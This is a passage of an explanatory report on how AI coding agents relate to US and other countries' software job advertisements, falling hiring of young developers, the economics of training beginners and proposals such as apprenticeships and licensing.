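Job advertisements respond faster than employment. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, US advertisements for software developers rose almost 15% between the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025 and the summer of 2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell 7%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in the year to May 2026 and jobs with AI in the title for 37%, with some jobs in both groups.

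Software job advertisements were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Indeed's researchers point out that advertisements for other occupations exposed to AI, which had fallen the most since 2022, also recovered faster than average. This could be because agents raise demand for people who can direct them, or it could simply be a rebound from a deep slump.

Hiring has fallen even as job openings have increased. Rachitsky reports that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the twelve months to April 2026, down from a peak of 239,000 in 2022. Hires have fallen every year since that peak. Since January 2024, openings for engineers have risen 44% while hires have fallen 17%. Rachitsky thinks good engineers have become harder to find. Some firms also advertise jobs they don't intend to fill. Pallás cites an estimate by the recruiting-software company Greenhouse that these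 made up 18% to 22% of the advertisements on its platform.

Firms have cut back on software staff mostly by leaving jobs unfilled, rather than by dismissing engineers in large numbers. Pallás calculates that software job advertisements fell by around 70% from their peak, while employment in computer systems design fell by 5%.

The picture is also mixed in other countries. In Australia, employment in software development had grown 25% since November 2022, to about 199,000 people, according to a government study cited in Information Age's *Why developer jobs are growing and nobody can get hired* (2026). In Britain, software job advertisements on Indeed had risen 14% by August 2026, although employers were advertising about 10% fewer jobs overall than in January 2025. Anghel's *AI is creating a two-speed jobs market in the UK, Indeed says* (2026) reports that much of the increase came from senior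 and AI-related roles. By contrast, Indeed found that software's share of all job advertisements had not been rising in Germany and France.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

The most detailed evidence on beginners comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's payroll records to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers at the same set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do or help with, and divides them into five groups.

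Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people but weren't dismissing them faster.

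The 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, including customer service. Information Age, citing the same research group's payroll data, reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by almost 20% from its late-2022 peak. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also gives a fall of nearly 20% but dates it from 2024. The July 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows large declines for developers in this age group, modest declines for those slightly older, and growth for the rest.

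ADP's clients aren't typical of all employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's payroll data and 2 points in a large national survey. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the two sources agreed closely, at 23 and 21 points. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a different national survey and found that the number of young people in exposed jobs had fallen relative to other workers but had barely changed in absolute terms. The fall is therefore fairly well established for office work like software, but doubtful for the economy as a whole.

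### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

The slump in US software hiring began nine months before ChatGPT appeared. Pallás found that advertisements for developers peaked on 28 February 2022, two weeks before the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. More than half of the total fall happened before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates hit software hard because firms pay engineers now for programs that will earn money years later.

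Firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when advertisements for software jobs reached 2.3 times their earlier level. Crane and Soto found that by 2025, employment in the industries with the most programmers was close to its pre-pandemic trend. An ordinary correction after the hiring boom could explain much of the change in employment in those industries, but not why programmers' share of their jobs fell.

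American tax rules also changed in 2022. Firms could no longer deduct the full cost of research and development, including developers' salaries, in the year they paid it, and had to spread the deduction over five years. A firm that spent all its revenue on developers could owe tax despite making no profit. Studies disagree about whether the rule reduced research spending. Congress reversed it for domestic work in July 2025.

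Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations on their data. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the gap for young workers, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and may capture the effect on construction better than the effect on software. The pandemic boom in exposed occupations had already worn off by November 2022, and young workers' employment then fell well below its earlier relative level.

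The gap also remained when technology firms and computer occupations were left out. This makes it unlikely that the tax rule caused the whole pattern, because the rule wouldn't have affected young customer service workers. But this test can't rule out an effect on developers, because it excludes them.

The economists think other causes contributed to the decline. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), after controlling for everything that affected all of a firm's staff alike, they found that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. Exposed jobs also mostly require degrees, and when the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell from 18 points to 9. This might mean that graduates had separate problems, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, or that AI is best at what people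 learn in formal education.

Evidence from firms also suggests that AI has played a part. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. These firms may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. Even so, the most plausible explanation is that interest rates and over-hiring caused most of the fall in 2022 and 2023, and that AI has contributed since then, affecting beginners most.

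Job advertisements began to recover at about the time that agents arrived, interest rates fell and Congress reversed the tax rule, so the recovery is weak evidence that agents create jobs for engineers.

### How beginners become maintainers

In *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification* (2026), Jonathan Bellack, who writes about the governance of technology platforms, describes how software engineers usually advance. They start with low-risk work, such as fixing a bug or adding a minor feature. As they prove themselves, they get larger projects, and eventually they design whole systems.

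Fixing the bug in the booking program that sent two reminders to patients who had moved an appointment would have been a good job for a beginner. Working out why the first fix failed would have taught them how the program stores its data. Someone who has fixed fifty such bugs knows the program well and can also guess the likely causes of bugs in programs they have never seen. When an agent fixes the bug in ten minutes, the company gets the same fix, but no beginner gains the experience that could let them take charge of the program five years later.

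Agents are best at fixing small, well-described faults, so firms have good reason to hand over this work first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. Firms want more of this knowledge but are giving fewer people the practice they need to acquire it.

Beginners who do get hired may learn more slowly if they hand their work to AI, as many participants did in Shen and Tamkin's trial. They could also learn faster, because an agent will explain unfamiliar code as often as they ask, which few senior colleagues have time to do, and can help them attempt larger projects sooner. But Bellack worries that a beginner with several agents can do far more damage than one fixing minor bugs by hand.

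### Why a firm may not train its own

Training beginners has always been a financial risk for the firm that pays for it. Suppose a beginner costs $120,000 a year and does work worth $80,000 a year for the first two years, so the firm spends a net $80,000 on training. If the engineer's work is then worth $40,000 a year more than their pay, the firm breaks even if they stay another two years. A rival that trained nobody has no training cost to recover, so it can offer the engineer $30,000 a year more and still profit.

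Agents make training beginners a bigger financial risk for firms because they do a beginner's early work for very little money. If that work is now worth only $20,000 a year to the firm, training a beginner costs $200,000, and the firm needs the engineer to stay for five years afterwards instead of two to recover that cost. Each firm does better by hiring engineers whom others have trained, but this works only as long as enough other firms keep training them.

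New job advertisements are concentrated in senior roles, which is consistent with firms preferring engineers whose training another employer paid for, although senior engineers may simply get more out of agents. A smaller supply of trained engineers does no harm if agents really have made beginners unnecessary, but if firms are relying on each other to do the training, the industry may end up with fewer experienced engineers than its firms want.

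### Five years before anyone notices

Hiring fewer beginners takes years to reduce the number of experienced engineers. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 experienced engineers, 50 leave the profession each year and firms hire 50 beginners, who take five years to become experienced, so the total stays constant. If firms halve their hiring to 25 a year, the total stays at 1,000 for five more years, then falls by 25 a year.

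| Year after the cut | Beginners who become experienced | Engineers who leave | Experienced engineers at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50 a year | 50 a year | 1,000 |
| 6 | 25 | 50 | 975 |
| 10 | 25 | 50 | 875 |
| 15 | 25 | 50 | 750 |

For five years, the beginners hired before the cut keep the country's number of experienced engineers at 1,000, and firms save money on training. From the sixth year, that number falls by 25 a year.

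Firms can't fix the shortage quickly. If they notice it at the end of the sixth year and go back to hiring 50 beginners a year, the first of them become experienced in the twelfth year. By then the number of experienced engineers has fallen to 850, and it stays there unless firms hire more than 50 beginners a year. Real shortages would be milder, because higher pay would persuade some engineers to retire later or return from other jobs.

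A smaller number of engineers may still be enough. In the fifteenth year, 750 engineers can do the work of 1,000 if each does a third more, and METR's estimates for researchers at Anthropic already exceed that. But there will probably be more work, since agents add code much faster than people did and people have so far made most of the later changes to it. Whether 750 are enough depends on how much maintenance agents do by the 2040s, which nobody can forecast well. Firms that cut beginners now are betting that agents will do enough of it, and if they are wrong, they will need at least five years to correct the mistake.

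### Fewer students

Students have started to respond, and total enrolment in computing degrees in the United States fell in autumn 2026. That total includes students who enrolled before the decline began, so the number starting a degree has probably fallen by a larger percentage.

For an individual student this may be a sensible choice, and it means less competition for the remaining beginners' jobs, but it also lengthens the delay. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 finishes in 2030 and becomes an experienced engineer around 2035. If firms decide in 2031 to hire more beginners, they will find fewer graduates, and a student who changes their mind then will need about nine years to become experienced.

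### Portfolios, apprenticeships and licences

Some proposals put the responsibility on beginners. Andrew Lai runs an Australian government-funded centre that helps small businesses adopt AI. He writes in Information Age that nearly everyone who recently applied for junior jobs at the centre claimed to use AI every day, but very few could show anything they had built with it. He advises beginners to build several things and employers to ask to see them running.

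Building a program in a weekend is cheap and probably helps people find a first job. But such a program has no long-standing customers, no rules that look pointless and no code written by someone who has since left, so it teaches little about maintenance. A beginner might learn more by taking over a neglected open-source project, as newcomers have often done.

Bellack proposes an apprenticeship modelled on architecture. Young architects start at the edge of a project, with analysis and visualisation, rather than by laying bricks. Licensed architects review their work and gradually involve them in the detailed drawings. Architecture firms accept that a junior will cost more than they bring in for several years. In Bellack's version for software, agents take the place of the builders, and apprentices learn to write specifications and check the results without first spending years writing code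 by hand.

An apprenticeship made up entirely of reviewing code might produce poor reviewers. In experiments on people who code with AI, those who had written the code themselves usually understood it better than those who had reviewed it. A firm could address this by having apprentices do some repairs by hand, much as medical schools have students examine patients whom a specialist has already diagnosed. The firm would be paying for work that an agent could do faster, as a training expense.

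Bellack also suggests certifying software engineers. An American architect needs a degree, must pass a six-part exam and often needs years of documented experience before being allowed to approve plans. A similar licence would give customers some assurance about whoever signs off a program that handles medical records. If the law required such a signature, firms would have to employ people who could give it.

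A licence wouldn't stop firms from hiring away each other's trainees, and might even encourage it, because rivals could see which engineers had been well trained. But it would make training worth more to apprentices, who could accept lower pay for a few years in return for a qualification that any employer recognises. Becoming a licensed architect usually takes more than ten years from the start of college, so a comparable scheme that began in 2027 would produce its first licensed engineers in the late 2030s.
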